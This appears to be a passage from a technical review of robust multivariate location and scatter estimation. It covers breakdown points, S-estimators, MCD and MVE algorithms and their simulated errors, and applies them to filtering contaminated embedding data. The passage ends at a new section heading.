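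The limit for affine equivariant location estimators was still not fully settled when *Breakdown and Groups* appeared. Their breakdown point cannot exceed about one half, the bound for all estimators that follow shifts, and some data sets force a lower value. If equal thirds of the records lie at the corners of a triangle, symmetry means that every affine equivariant estimator must return the triangle's centre. Moving the records at one corner arbitrarily far away moves the estimate arbitrarily far too, so the breakdown point cannot exceed one third. In p dimensions the limit for such data is 1/(p + 1). Rousseeuw's (2005) discussion of the paper shows that, for data in general position, the scatter ceiling ⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋/n also holds for location if the estimate always keeps some distance from the edge of the data cloud, as the MCD does. An estimator that exceeded the ceiling would sometimes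 have to place its estimate at or near the edge, where it would describe the centre poorly.

Whether to require affine equivariance is partly a practical matter. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, agree with Hampel that it is not always necessary, and find it harder to justify in two or more dimensions than in one. But they add that outliers do not always show up in single coordinates, and that finding the hidden ones seems to require some form of equivariance. The document with two contradictory quality scores is an example of a hidden outlier. For estimating location, the spatial median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, is an intermediate choice. It follows shifts and rotations but not unequal rescaling of the axes, and its breakdown point is one half in any number of dimensions.

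Davies and Gather also observe that prior knowledge of the possible range of a location can give a breakdown point of 1. Many embedding models scale every vector, poisoned or clean, to length 1, so the range is known in advance. Replacing a share ε of the records then moves the ordinary mean by at most 2ε, and by the formal definition the mean never breaks down. At 20 percent contamination, however, it can still move by 0.4, which is 40 percent of the length of each vector.

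## 1996–2002: why a high breakdown point did not guarantee a good estimate

By the mid-1990s, statisticians could choose among several affine equivariant estimators with breakdown points near one half. *Robustness Properties of S-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Shape in High Dimension* (Rocke, 1996) showed that a common type of S-estimator hardly rejects outliers when records have many coordinates. *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithms for High Breakdown Regression Estimators* (Hawkins and Olive, 2002) then argued that the software in use did not compute the estimators that the breakdown theorems describe. Either problem can spoil an estimate even when far fewer than half the records are contaminated.

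### Why S-estimators stop rejecting outliers

An S-estimator gives each record a weight that depends on its distance d from the centre. Tukey's biweight sets this weight to (1 − (d/c)²)² for distances up to c and to zero beyond that. When records have a single coordinate, the version with a 50 percent breakdown point gives no weight to any record more than 1.55 estimated standard deviations from the centre. One would expect it to give no weight to obvious outliers in higher dimensions too.

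A high breakdown point does not guarantee a good estimate, because the estimator can still give considerable weight to moderate outliers. In 20 dimensions, the squared distances of clean normal records average 20, with a standard deviation of 6.32. Rocke calculates that the biweight S-estimator gives zero weight only to records with a squared distance above 94.5, almost 12 standard deviations above the average. A clean record lies that far out with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Only one clean record in 200 has a squared distance above 40, but a record at 40 still gets a weight of 0.33, more than half the 0.62 given to a record at the average.

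The cause is that c has to grow with the dimension p to preserve the breakdown point. For a breakdown point of one half, the average of ρ over clean data must equal half of its maximum. In high dimensions, the distances of clean normal records cluster around √p, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever p is, so ρ has to reach half its maximum near √p. The biweight's ρ does so at 0.454c, which makes c about 2.2√p. A record therefore has to lie more than twice as far out as an ordinary one before it gets zero weight, even though clean records hardly differ in distance. For 768-dimensional embeddings, clean normal records would lie about 27.7 from the centre, and the weight would reach zero only at about 61. A record at 41.6, one and a half times the ordinary distance, would get a weight of 0.29, against 0.63 for an ordinary record.

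Rocke defines the asymptotic rejection probability α as the share of clean records that get zero weight in large samples. The theorem in the paper covers every smooth ρ that rises up to a cutoff, stays flat after it, and adapts to the dimension only by rescaling. For all of these, α tends to zero as p grows. For normal data and large p,

ln α ≈ (p/2)(ln k − k + 1),

where k is the squared cutoff distance divided by p. The biweight with 50 percent breakdown has k = 4.85, so ln α ≈ −1.13p. This gives about 10⁻⁴⁹ at p = 100.

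When α is tiny, the estimator's efficiency for location on clean normal data approaches 100 percent as p grows, because the estimator becomes very close to the ordinary mean, which is fully efficient on such data. Its breakdown point is still one half, but distant outliers can move the estimate a long way. Masking makes this worse, because outliers that inflate the scatter matrix also gain weight.

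### Rejecting at a chosen rate

Rocke's paper proposes letting the shape of the weight function change with p, so that the user can set the breakdown point and α separately. One such function, the translated biweight, gives full weight up to some distance M, after which the weight decreases to zero. This only partly solves the problem, because with a breakdown point of one half, its α cannot exceed that of a function that gives full weight up to a cutoff and none beyond it, for which ln α ≈ −0.15p.

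The other proposal, the biflat, can hold α at 1 percent in four or more dimensions. Its ρ is flat near the centre, rises only in a band around the typical distance, and is flat again beyond the band. It gives zero weight to records far outside the band and to records unusually close to the centre.

The biflat has drawbacks. In high dimensions its efficiency is 87 percent for α = 1 percent and 94 percent for α = 0.1 percent. A small share ε of bad records can move the biweight's location estimate by about ε√p, and the biflat's by 1.36 or 1.21 times as much, depending on α. At p = 768 and 1 percent contamination, that is 0.28 standard deviations for the biweight and up to 0.38 for the biflat. The biflat's largest drawback is that its estimate reacts more strongly when a few records move slightly. Rocke's measure of this reaction is 1.59 for the biweight and 1.26√p for the biflat with α = 1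 percent, or 12.6 at p = 100. The trade-off seems fair where gross outliers are the main worry.

The biflat can also become unstable in small samples with heavy contamination. If the clean records have short distances and the outliers long ones, the band may fall in the gap between them, so that no record gets any weight. Rocke avoids this by setting the scale so that roughly the median distance matches its value for normal data, instead of fixing the average of ρ.

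The MVE and MCD do not have the biweight's problem, since they use a hard cutoff and leave out up to half the clean records. *Discussion of "The power of monitoring"* (2018) describes how an S-estimator with a suitable ρ can imitate the MCD's hard rejection.

An experiment in Rocke's paper shows that much also depends on how the estimate is computed. It uses 50 records in 10 dimensions and adds 5 to every coordinate of some of them, which puts them 15.8 standard deviations from the rest. The two estimators tested, the biweight and the biflat, both have a nominal breakdown point of 40 percent, the maximum for this sample size. When the iterations start from the mean and covariance matrix of the data before the shift, which no analyst would have, the biweight fails at 36 percent outliers and the biflat at 42 percent, close to the nominal value. When they start from the ordinary mean and covariance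 matrix of the contaminated data, the biweight fails at 10 percent and the biflat at 24 percent. The biweight's definition is the same in both runs, so its drop from 36 to 10 percent comes entirely from the starting point.

### Programs that only approximate the estimator

Finding a good starting point is the main difficulty for all high-breakdown methods. An exact search is rarely feasible, so programs try a limited number K of random draws. Hawkins and Olive ask how much of the guarantee still holds when programs do this.

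Their paper is about regression, the prediction of one variable from p others. The main example is least trimmed squares (LTS), which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. A program for LTS draws p records, fits the coefficients exactly to them, and then improves the fit by C-steps, which use residuals instead of the Mahalanobis distances used for the MCD. FastMCD has the same structure but draws p + 1 records. Hawkins and Olive say that several of their conclusions also apply to location and scatter, especially that a fixed number of draws is inadequate.

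The simplest of these conclusions comes from counting. A draw of p + 1 records is clean with probability (1 − ε)^(p+1), so the number of draws needed for a 99 percent chance of at least one clean draw is

K = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^(p+1)).

| Coordinates p | Draws needed at ε = 1% | At ε = 10% | At ε = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 40 | 500 |
| 50 | 6 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 11 | 190,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
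| 768 | 10,500 | 7 × 10³⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁵ |

At a thousand draws a second, 3 × 10¹⁰ draws take almost a year, and no computer will ever make 10⁷⁵ draws. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006), in *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*, give slightly lower figures for regression at 20 percent contamination, because each regression draw needs one record fewer. Regression with 20 coefficients takes 398 draws, and with 100 coefficients it takes more than 22 billion.

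Programs often use 500 draws. Hawkins and Olive use the formula to calculate the share of outliers at which 500 draws still have an 80 percent chance of including a clean one. That share is 24 percent at p = 20 and 11 percent at p = 50. They report that the formula agrees very well with Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's simulation of their own MCD algorithm. At p = 768, the formula gives 0.7 percent. The size of the data set does not appear in the formula, so a larger corpus with the same share of bad records is no easier to handle.

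A clean draw may still give a poor starting estimate. For regression with normal predictors and errors, Hawkins and Olive derive the exact distribution of the coefficient error from one clean draw, and small errors are extremely rare when p is large. The error of the best of K draws shrinks no faster than K^(−1/p), so halving it takes about 2^p times as many draws, or roughly a million times as many at p = 20.

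They also explain why earlier simulations had looked reassuring. There are only 161,700 possible draws of three records from 100, and the best of 3,000 random draws typically ranks about 37th among them, which is good enough for most purposes. With draws of 20 records from the same 100, about 10¹⁷ possible draws are typically better than the best of 3,000 random ones.

### Breakdown and consistency of the programs

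The paper also makes the stronger claim that the programs' breakdown point is close to zero in large samples. An adversary who knows the K draws needs to corrupt only one record in each, so the breakdown point is at most K/n. With 500 draws, that is 1 percent for 50,000 records and 0.05 percent for a million. Olive (2017) states a similar bound as a theorem in *Robust Multivariate Analysis*. Corrupting every record in every draw takes at most K(p + 1) records, a share that goes to zero as n grows.

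The worst-case bound is correct for an adversary who sees the draws first. Someone who plants poisoned pages on the web does not know which records a program will later draw, unless the program uses a fixed random seed and the attacker can predict the order of the records. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai state the guarantee in terms of probability: with enough draws, the program has at least the desired breakdown point with a probability of, say, 99 percent. For p = 20 and a million records, 500 draws protect against 20 percent contamination with 99 percent probability, although the worst-case bound for the same program is 0.05 percent. The probabilistic guarantee seems more relevant for a data holder who draws at random after collecting the data. It does not help at p = 100, where the required number of draws is infeasible.

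The other criticism is inconsistency, meaning the estimate does not converge to the correct value as n grows, even on clean data. Davies had proved in 1987 that exact S-estimators converge. For the exact MCD, Paindaveine and Van Bever, in *Inference on the Shape of Elliptical Distributions based on the MCD*, cite a thorough asymptotic study by Cator and Lopuhaä in 2010 and 2012. These proofs do not cover a program that picks the best of 500 draws. Such a program bases its starts on 500(p + 1) records however large the corpus is, so the error of its best start never shrinks to zero.

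C-steps bring in the rest of the records by refitting to those with the smallest residuals or distances. Hawkins and Olive cite earlier proofs that this refitting does not change the rate of convergence, so if the starting estimate does not converge, the result will not either. C-steps can still cut the error by a large factor at any given n, because the rate describes only how the error changes with n. Olive's 2017 theorem is also narrower on this point than the earlier paper, since it proves inconsistency only for draws without C-steps, although the book describes common MCD software as inconsistent too.

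Olive blames researchers' habit of proving theorems about an estimator that nobody can compute and then running their examples with a program that has different properties. According to Olive, researchers in much of the robust literature never say which of the two they are discussing.

### What concentration steps repair

A simulation by Hawkins and Olive shows that robust estimation can still work beyond 50 or so dimensions, even though the table of draws might make it look hopeless. They generated regression data with 1,000 records, 50 predictors and an intercept, and shifted the response of 400 records by six standard deviations of the error. A random draw of 51 records contains none of the shifted records about once in 500 billion attempts.

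In the simplest version, with normal predictors and outliers at random positions, the best of 10,000 draws without C-steps flagged 3 percent of the outliers. With C-steps, the best of only 100 draws flagged 67 percent. A fit to the 600 clean records alone, which requires knowing exactly which records are clean, flagged 60 percent by the same rule. So C-steps can reach a good fit even from a start that contains many bad records.

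C-steps fail when the bad records also have unusual predictors. In one design, the predictors of the 600 clean records form a flat disc, and those of the 400 outliers lie along an axis perpendicular to it. When each group followed its own regression almost exactly, C-steps from 100 draws found none of the outliers, although the fit to the clean records identified all of them. Any start that includes even one outlier leads to a fit that accommodates them all.

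Hawkins and Olive propose an algorithm called X-cluster for such data. It divides the records into groups of similar size according to their predictors and fits a regression within each group by minimising the sum of absolute residuals. Each fit then serves as a start for C-steps on the whole data set. Within a group, few records have extreme predictors, so the outliers lose most of their leverage on the fit. If many outliers fall into one group, fewer remain in the others. The starts improve as n grows because they use a fixed fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of records. X-cluster found all the outliers in the disc-and-axis design. It found only 3 percent in a design that placed the outliers' predictors in a separate cluster, but in that design the fit that accommodates the outliers has a better LTS value than the fit to the clean records.

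### The published replies

The journal printed the paper with comments. In *Comment*, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2002), whose Antwerp group had developed FastMCD, object to X-cluster's extreme computing load. In their experience, practitioners will rarely adopt a method that does not finish in a reasonable time. One start of X-cluster on the 1,000 simulated records took about four minutes on a 450 MHz processor, and 100 starts ran overnight. Hawkins and Olive had anticipated the complaint. They wrote that an analysis that takes ten hours and finds all the outliers is clearly better than one that takes ten seconds and misses most of them.

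Both positions have merit. Data sets of 1,000 records are no longer a problem, but the computation in each clustering pass grows as n times p². A million 768-dimensional embeddings would need over 200,000 times as much computation per pass as the simulated data did. The objection to X-cluster also does not weaken the argument about random draws.

Ricardo Maronna and Víctor Yohai contributed another comment in *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithm for High Breakdown Regression Estimators* (2002), and Hawkins and Olive wrote a rejoinder. The rejoinder partly concerns MM-estimators, a method of Yohai's that makes a high-breakdown starting estimate more efficient. As Olive restates the point, the theory of MM-estimators requires a starting estimate that is both consistent and resistant, but the software used a fixed number of random draws, which produced an estimate that was neither.

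In 2015, Maronna and Yohai changed the starts to 500 random draws plus the classical estimate. They proved that the resulting start for regression is consistent for a class of symmetric error distributions. Olive acknowledges this but says the start's breakdown point still goes to zero as n grows, and that the same method is likely to be inconsistent for location and scatter.

### Deterministic starts

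Random draws also mean that a different seed can produce a different estimate, as SAS (2012) warns users of its MCD routine. This is awkward for anyone who has to document why a record was removed from a training set. In 2010, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Tim Verdonck published a deterministic algorithm for the MCD that replaces the random draws with a few starting estimates computed from all the records, so the same data always give the same estimate.

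Deterministic starts also do not need the numbers of draws in the table, because they do not rely on chance to find p + 1 clean records. They need a starting estimate from which the C-steps can reach a good final estimate, and no count of draws can establish that they have one. Olive lists the deterministic MCD as a practical approximation "not backed by theory". If all of its starts are bad for a particular data set, rerunning it will not help.

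Even the classical mean and covariance matrix can be an adequate starting point for C-steps. Suppose 20 percent of the records form a distant cluster in 30 dimensions. Masking limits their squared distance along the direction of the cluster to 4, compared with 0.25 for the clean records. The other 29 directions add about 29 to every record, so the outliers average 33 and the clean records 29.25, with a standard deviation of about 7.6 in each group. The difference is small, but a C-step that keeps the nearest half of the data still drops a larger proportion of the outliers than of the clean records, and the share of outliers falls from 20 percent to about 14. The remaining outliers mask one another less, so the next step removes a larger proportion of them.

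Olive tested this procedure with ten C-steps. It separated the outliers in 17 of 20 runs with 9,000 records in 30 dimensions, where 20 percent of the records were outliers shifted by 2,000 standard deviations in every coordinate. It did so in 18 of 20 runs with 600 records in 50 dimensions, 10 percent outliers and a shift of 40. Both shifts are enormous. The head start also shrinks as the dimension p grows, because the gap between the two groups stays at 3.75 while the variation from record to record increases. At p = 768, the first C-step would lower the share of outliers only from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

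Heavier contamination needs a more resistant start. Olive starts from the half of the records closest to the vector of coordinate medians in Euclidean distance. In an example with 40 distant outliers among 100 records, too many for the classical start, this half is almost entirely clean. But Euclidean distance ignores correlations, so the half can include outliers that stand out only in a combination of coordinates. Olive also says that the estimators built on these starts may work poorly unless there are more than 20 times as many records as dimensions. For 768-dimensional embeddings, that means more than 15,360 records in each slice.

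### When a better search does not help

Some of the failures in these papers were unrelated to the search. Hawkins and Olive re-examined measurements of 87 men that the anthropologist Leonard Buxton published in 1920. For five of the men, or 6 percent of the records, someone had entered the stature as the head length, so the data describe people less than an inch tall with heads over five feet long. Six regression programs, four of them high-breakdown, predicted stature from head length and three other measurements. Five of the six fitted the erroneous records as if they were ordinary.

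The exception was a run of least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual, with up to 30,000 draws. Its fit was more useful than the one from the program's default setting, which had hidden the errors, even though its median squared residual was larger.

Salibian-Barrera and Yohai report figures that separate the two kinds of failure. They compare LTS with an S-estimator for regression, both with a breakdown point of one half. Rocke's problem does not arise here, because a regression residual is a single number whatever p is. With predictors and errors of unit variance, the maximum bias of the exact LTS coefficients is 1.02 at 10 percent contamination and 2.02 at 20 percent. The corresponding figures for the S-estimator are 0.88 and 1.65.

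In their simulations, the true coefficients are zero and the outliers lie far out on a line with a chosen slope. With 10 percent outliers on a line of slope 1, the fast LTS program followed the outliers in 66 percent of samples of 100 records with five coefficients, and the S-estimator program did so in 48 percent. With 10,000 records, the LTS rate rose to 78 percent and the S-estimator rate fell to 2 percent. The maximum biases probably explain the difference. At this contamination level, exact LTS can be wrong by a slope of 1 and the exact S-estimator cannot, so more data moves LTS towards the wrong answer and the S-estimator towards the right one.

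When 20 percent of the records are outliers on a line of slope 2.2, neither exact LTS nor the exact S-estimator should follow them in large samples. With 5,000 records and five coefficients, LTS followed the outliers in 2 percent of samples and the S-estimator in none. With 100 records, or 20 per coefficient, LTS followed them in 69 percent of samples and the S-estimator in 27 percent.

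## 2015–2017: the error measured at 10 and 20 percent contamination

Rocke's formulas and the counts of random draws both predict large errors well below the breakdown point, but they do not give the size of the error in a particular data set. Maronna and Yohai (2015) measured it by simulation in *Robust and efficient estimation of multivariate scatter and location*. They used data sets with 20 coordinates and 100 records, for which the breakdown point can be at most 40 percent. With outliers concentrated on one side of the clean data, the worst average error of the MVE was 11.0 at 10 percent contamination and 56.4 at 20 percent. On the same scale, the ordinary covariance matrix of clean data has an error of about 2.1.

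### How the experiment works

For each setting, Maronna and Yohai drew 500 samples from a normal distribution with p independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. This loses no generality because the estimators are affine equivariant. They altered a share ε of the records. To make a shift outlier, they replaced only the first coordinate, x₁, with γx₁ + K. With γ = 0, every outlier has exactly the value K in that coordinate, and with γ = 0.5, the values vary around K with half the original standard deviation. Radial outliers lie far out in all directions instead of on one side.

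The harm the outliers do depends on K, which sets their distance, and the most harmful K differs between estimators. Maronna and Yohai therefore varied K and reported each estimator's average loss over the 500 samples at the K where that average was highest. Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2011) report the same dependence on distance for very robust regression.

The loss for an estimated scatter matrix Σ̂ is

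D = trace(Σ̂) − log|Σ̂| − p,

where |Σ̂| is the determinant. If λ₁, …, λₚ are the eigenvalues of Σ̂, this equals the sum of λⱼ − ln λⱼ − 1 over all p directions. Each term is zero when the estimated variance has its true value of 1. An eigenvalue of 2 adds 0.3 to the loss, one of 10 adds 6.7 and one of 40 adds 35. For clean data the ordinary covariance matrix has an average loss of about p(p + 1)/(2n), to leading order, which gives the 2.1 for 20 coordinates and 100 records. The loss for location is the squared distance between the estimated and the true centre.

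The table gives the scatter losses for p = 20 and concentrated shift outliers. The kurtosis-based start finds a first estimate without relying only on random draws.

| Estimator | 10%, n = 100 | 10%, n = 200 | 10%, n = 400 | 20%, n = 100 | 20%, n = 200 | 20%, n = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVE | 11.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 41.6 |
| MCD, reweighted | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 25.6 |
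| Bisquare S-estimator, MVE start | 12.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Bisquare S-estimator, kurtosis-based start | 10.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Rocke's estimator, kurtosis-based start | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

"Bisquare" is another name for Tukey's biweight. A loss of 36.1 can hide outliers. If the excess over 2.1 comes from one inflated direction, the estimated standard deviation in that direction is about six times too large. A record 12 standard deviations out then appears to be only about two out, and no sensible cutoff would flag it. The same estimator also misplaces the centre. Its location loss is 13.8, which means a typical error of 3.7 standard deviations, whereas replacing 20 percent of the records can move the median of a single normal coordinate by at most 0.52 standard deviations. Rocke's estimator has a location loss of 0.52, or an error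 of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for the mean of 100 clean records.

Maronna and Yohai tuned Rocke's estimator to 90 percent efficiency on clean normal data, so it resists contamination without having very low precision. They used a smoother version of the biflat, with weights that fall off as a parabola on both sides of the typical squared distance.

### The kurtosis-based start

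*Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation* (Peña and Prieto, 2007) introduced the procedure that gives the better starting point. Maronna and Yohai call it KSD, for "kurtosis plus specific directions". It is a version of the Stahel–Donoho estimator that searches a short list of promising directions instead of all directions.

The program first rescales the data so that the ordinary mean is zero and the ordinary covariance matrix is the identity. It then looks for directions in which the projected data have the largest or smallest kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Normal data have a kurtosis of 3. The program searches both extremes because a small cluster far from the rest raises the kurtosis along its direction, while a cluster that contains nearly half of the data lowers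 it towards 1. It also adds random directions, chosen by stratified sampling that should hit outliers more often than simple random sampling. It computes the outlyingness of every record across all these directions, sets aside the suspected outliers and repeats the procedure until nothing changes. The mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records are the starting estimate.

No general theorem gives the breakdown point of this procedure. Maronna and Yohai prove that it is one half for an infinitely large sample whose outliers all sit at one distant point. In that case, the direction of that point is always among those that maximize or minimize the kurtosis. They also cite simulations by Peña and Prieto that suggest the procedure is reliable with as many as 40 percent outliers.

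### A failed search and a biased estimator

Some estimates in the simulations fail because the program misses the solution that defines the estimator, and others because the estimator itself gives the outliers too much weight. Comparing rows that differ in only one respect separates the two causes fairly well.

When the outliers are concentrated, the weight function affects the loss much more than the start does. The bisquare S-estimator does badly mostly because its weights hardly reject outliers in 20 dimensions. At 20 percent contamination, the kurtosis-based start lowers its loss from 36.1 to 27.3, and using four times as many records lowers it only to 25.4. From the same start, Rocke's estimator has a loss of 6.7, which falls to 2.2 with the larger sample. Even from the poor MVE start, its loss is only 5.9 with 100 records.

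The starting estimate matters more when the outliers keep half their spread. Rocke's estimator then has a loss of 37.0 with 100 records and 34.2 with 400 if it starts from the MVE, compared with 12.5 and 8.5 if it starts from the kurtosis-based estimate. The weights are the same in both cases, so a good weight function does not make up for a poor starting estimate.

For the MVE, increasing n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss from 11.0 to 3.8 at 10 percent contamination, but more data barely help at 20 percent. The random search used to compute the MVE probably explains most of this difference. Maronna and Yohai used 1,000 random draws of p + 1 records each. With 100 records in 20 dimensions, about 83 of the draws contain no outlier at 10 percent contamination, but only about five do at 20 percent. A larger sample hardly changes those numbers. The next table lists the expected number of outlier-free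 draws alongside the losses at 20 percent contamination, with five records per dimension and concentrated outliers.

| Coordinates p | Records n | Clean draws among 1,000 | MVE | MCD | Rocke's estimator, kurtosis-based start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 219 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 62 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 9.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 18 | 21.9 | 35.1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 6.7 |
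| 30 | 150 | 0.4 | 177.5 | 46.9 | 14.5 |

The MVE's loss jumps at the point where clean draws become rare. The MCD's loss instead rises steadily, from 19.7 to 46.9. Sampling noise explains little of that rise, since the loss of the ordinary covariance matrix on clean data would increase only from about 0.6 to 3.1.

Even a perfect search would leave some of the MCD's error. *The Finite Sample Breakdown Point of PCS* (2014) gives an example with 100 records in two dimensions, 30 of which form a cluster of outliers. One subset of 52 records includes 27 of the outliers, yet its covariance matrix has a smaller determinant than that of any subset of 52 good records. Because the MCD selects the subset with the smallest determinant, it would choose this subset over any clean one. The paper proves that its own estimator, PCS, has the highest possible breakdown point, but it treats low bias as a separate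 aim that few robust estimators were designed to meet.

The value of 6.7 for Rocke's estimator looks out of line in the table and may be too low. In a comparison with another estimator, Maronna and Yohai give a second set of results for what appears to be the same setting. There the loss for Rocke's estimator is 10.6 with 100 records, 5.2 with 200 and 3.6 with 400, which fits the trend over the other dimensions better. Rocke's estimator does far better than the rest either way, but the rise from 4.0 to 6.7 probably understates how much the second 10 percent of contamination increases its loss.

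These numbers come from the 2015 preprint. The journal version, Maronna and Yohai (2017), still recommends Rocke's type of estimator for 15 or more dimensions and an MM-estimator with a particular weight function for fewer, both with the kurtosis-based start. The results for ten dimensions show why the choice depends on the number of dimensions. At 20 percent concentrated contamination, the MM-estimator's error is 6.6 with 50 records, compared with 9.4 for Rocke's, but Rocke's has the lower error with 200 records (2.6 against 3.5).

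### Outliers in all directions

Radial outliers do far less damage. When they make up 20 percent of 100 records in 20 dimensions, the bisquare S-estimator has a loss of 4.8 with the MVE start and 3.4 with the kurtosis-based start, and Rocke's estimator has a loss of 4.5. Only the raw MVE does badly, with a loss of 21.7. With 400 records, the S-estimator's loss with the kurtosis-based start falls to 0.7, close to the ordinary covariance matrix's loss of 0.5 on clean data.

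Tyler found the same contrast between scattered and aligned outliers for M-estimators, so the contamination fraction alone says little about the error to expect.

### Few records per dimension

Maronna and Yohai remark that, in their experiments, the breakdown point "may be much lower than expected" when n/p is about 5 or less. They say this while explaining why starts from random draws are unsatisfactory. The remark is an observation about programs, not a theorem, so it does not contradict the ceiling of 40 percent at n/p = 5, which still holds for an exactly computed estimator.

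The clearest example in their tables is the Stahel–Donoho estimator with directions from the kurtosis-based procedure, whose loss falls sharply when there are more records per dimension (n/p). At 20 percent concentrated contamination, raising n/p from 5 to 10 reduces its loss from 98.0 to 12.3 in 15 dimensions, from 92.0 to 17.1 in 20, and from 98.7 to 29.7 in 30. In 20 dimensions, the other estimators do not improve this sharply. The MVE is as bad with 200 records as with 100, so a low n/p cannot be the main reason for its failure.

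Maronna (2017), in *Improving the Peña-Prieto “KSD” procedure*, found that the kurtosis-based start (KSD) can yield "totally useless values" when at least 20 percent of the records are bad and n/p is below 10. The main example has 100 records in 30 dimensions, with 20 percent shift outliers at K = 13. The formal ceiling here is 35 percent. Maronna generated 200 samples and started Rocke's estimator from KSD each time. With concentrated outliers, the loss was below 8 in 30 percent of the samples and above 42 in the rest. With outliers that kept half their spread, the loss was below 8 in about 20 percent of the samples and above 35 in the rest.

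The ordinary covariance matrix of the same contaminated data would have a loss of about 29 when the outliers are concentrated, so the robust estimate was worse than the ordinary one in 70 percent of the samples.

A mean loss of 30 would here describe an estimator that either works or fails outright, but the same mean could describe one that is always mediocre. Someone with a single data set gets one of the two outcomes and has no true scatter matrix to check it against. Maronna reports that medians or trimmed means lead to essentially the same comparison between methods, which supports the ranking but does not show that person whether their own estimate failed.

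### Why 20 percent is an awkward share for kurtosis

A short calculation suggests why the trouble begins near 20 percent. Suppose a share ε of the records sits at one point very far from the others. Along the direction of that point, the kurtosis approaches

1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 3.

The kurtosis in the direction of the outliers is 8.1 at 10 percent contamination, well above the normal value of 3, but only 3.25 at 20 percent. At 21 percent it equals 3, so kurtosis no longer distinguishes that direction from any other. For concentrated outliers at K = 13, as in Maronna's example, the kurtosis is 7.3 at 10 percent contamination and 3.1 at 20 percent. With 100 normal records, the sampling error of a kurtosis is about 0.5, and a search over many directions in 30 dimensions will find more extreme values by chance. In an infinite sample the direction of the outliers is still a local extreme, as the limited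 theorem requires, but 100 records are too few to reveal it.

At this share of outliers, the procedure has to rely on its random directions, and the original program used only 10 per coordinate. Maronna's first change is to use 50 per coordinate, with a minimum of 1,000. This helped with dispersed outliers but not with concentrated ones. The second change adds directions from the centre to the records, since one of them should point at the outliers. Using all n records would take time proportional to n², so after the initial rescaling the program uses only the records closest to the centre and those farthest from it, up to 5p of each.

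Including the closest records makes sense because Maronna found that the outliers had the smallest rescaled distances, "contrary to expectation". The earlier calculation for 30 dimensions also predicts the opposite, with average squared distances of 33 for the outliers and 29 for the clean records. The note does not explain the discrepancy.

With both changes, the results for concentrated outliers became very stable and the losses much lower. For dispersed outliers, the results became more stable and the losses generally lower. The average loss also improved clearly when Maronna varied K from 1 to 30. The changes increase computing time only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.97 seconds for 2,000 records in 100 dimensions. *R/KurtSDNew.R*, a file of R code for the procedure, sets the number of random directions by a rule of the same form. Anyone who uses this start on a small slice should check which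 version their software contains.

### Other measurements, and an unexplained failure

Agostinelli, Leung and colleagues (2014), in *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter …*, measured the same loss with a different kind of outlier. They put all the bad records at one point, in the direction where the clean data vary least, and moved that point up to 100 standard deviations out. They used 500 samples for each setting, each with ten records per dimension.

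| Estimator | p = 10, 5% | p = 10, 10% | p = 20, 5% | p = 20, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCD (FastMCD) | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 130.9 |
| Bisquare S-estimator, fast algorithm | 1.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 204.8 |
| Bisquare S-estimator, MVE start | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

The MCD's error again grows quickly with the dimension. In 20 dimensions, increasing contamination from 5 to 10 percent raises the error more than twentyfold, so 20 percent is not a universal threshold. At 10 percent, Maronna and Yohai found a loss of only 16.5 for the MCD with the same sample size and dimension. The two experiments used different software and different outliers, and either difference could explain the gap.

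The two S-estimator rows are more informative because they share a definition and a nominal breakdown point of one half, and differ only in the program used. The loss is 204.8 with one program and 7.9 with the other. Someone who reads that an analysis "used an S-estimator with 50 percent breakdown" still doesn't know which error to expect.

Agostinelli and colleagues also tested contamination of single coordinates. If each coordinate has a 5 percent chance of being bad, 64 percent of records with 20 coordinates have at least one bad value, and the loss of the MCD exceeds 500. For equivariant location estimators with a nominal breakdown point of one half, the breakdown point under this kind of contamination drops to 1 − 0.5^(1/p), where p is the number of coordinates, or 3.4 percent for p = 20. This could matter for a table of quality scores from 20 separate classifiers, each of which sometimes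 fails. Leung (2016) reports in *Robust Estimation and Inference under Cellwise and Casewise Contamination* that Maronna, in the published discussion of this work, suggested a Rocke-type function to make the proposed remedy robust in higher dimensions. Leung built such a version.

In the 2015 preprint, Maronna and Yohai tested DetMM, an MM-estimator with deterministic starts that Hubert, Rousseeuw and two co-workers published that year. With shift outliers in 20 dimensions and 100 records, its loss was 27.0 at 10 percent contamination and 213.7 at 20 percent. With 400 records, the loss at 20 percent was still 156.8. Under radial contamination, DetMM did about as well as Rocke's estimator. Maronna and Yohai write that they could not explain the result, and the abstract of the journal version does not mention DetMM. One unexplained simulation is weak evidence against the method, but it does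 show that making the starts deterministic does not by itself make them good.

Estimators also disagree on real data with few records per dimension, although nobody knows which records are true outliers. Maronna and Yohai analysed 48 wines of one class with 13 measurements each, or 3.7 records per dimension. Rocke's estimator flagged eight possible outliers, the MM-estimator six and DetMM five. The bisquare S-estimator, like the classical covariance matrix, flagged none. Agostinelli and colleagues used 53 rock samples with 20 chemical measurements each, or 2.7 records per dimension. The fast S-estimator flagged 9 rocks, the S-estimator with the MVE start 11, the MCD 15 and Rocke's estimator 16. The classical estimate flagged none.

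## 2009–2026: estimators for data with few records per dimension

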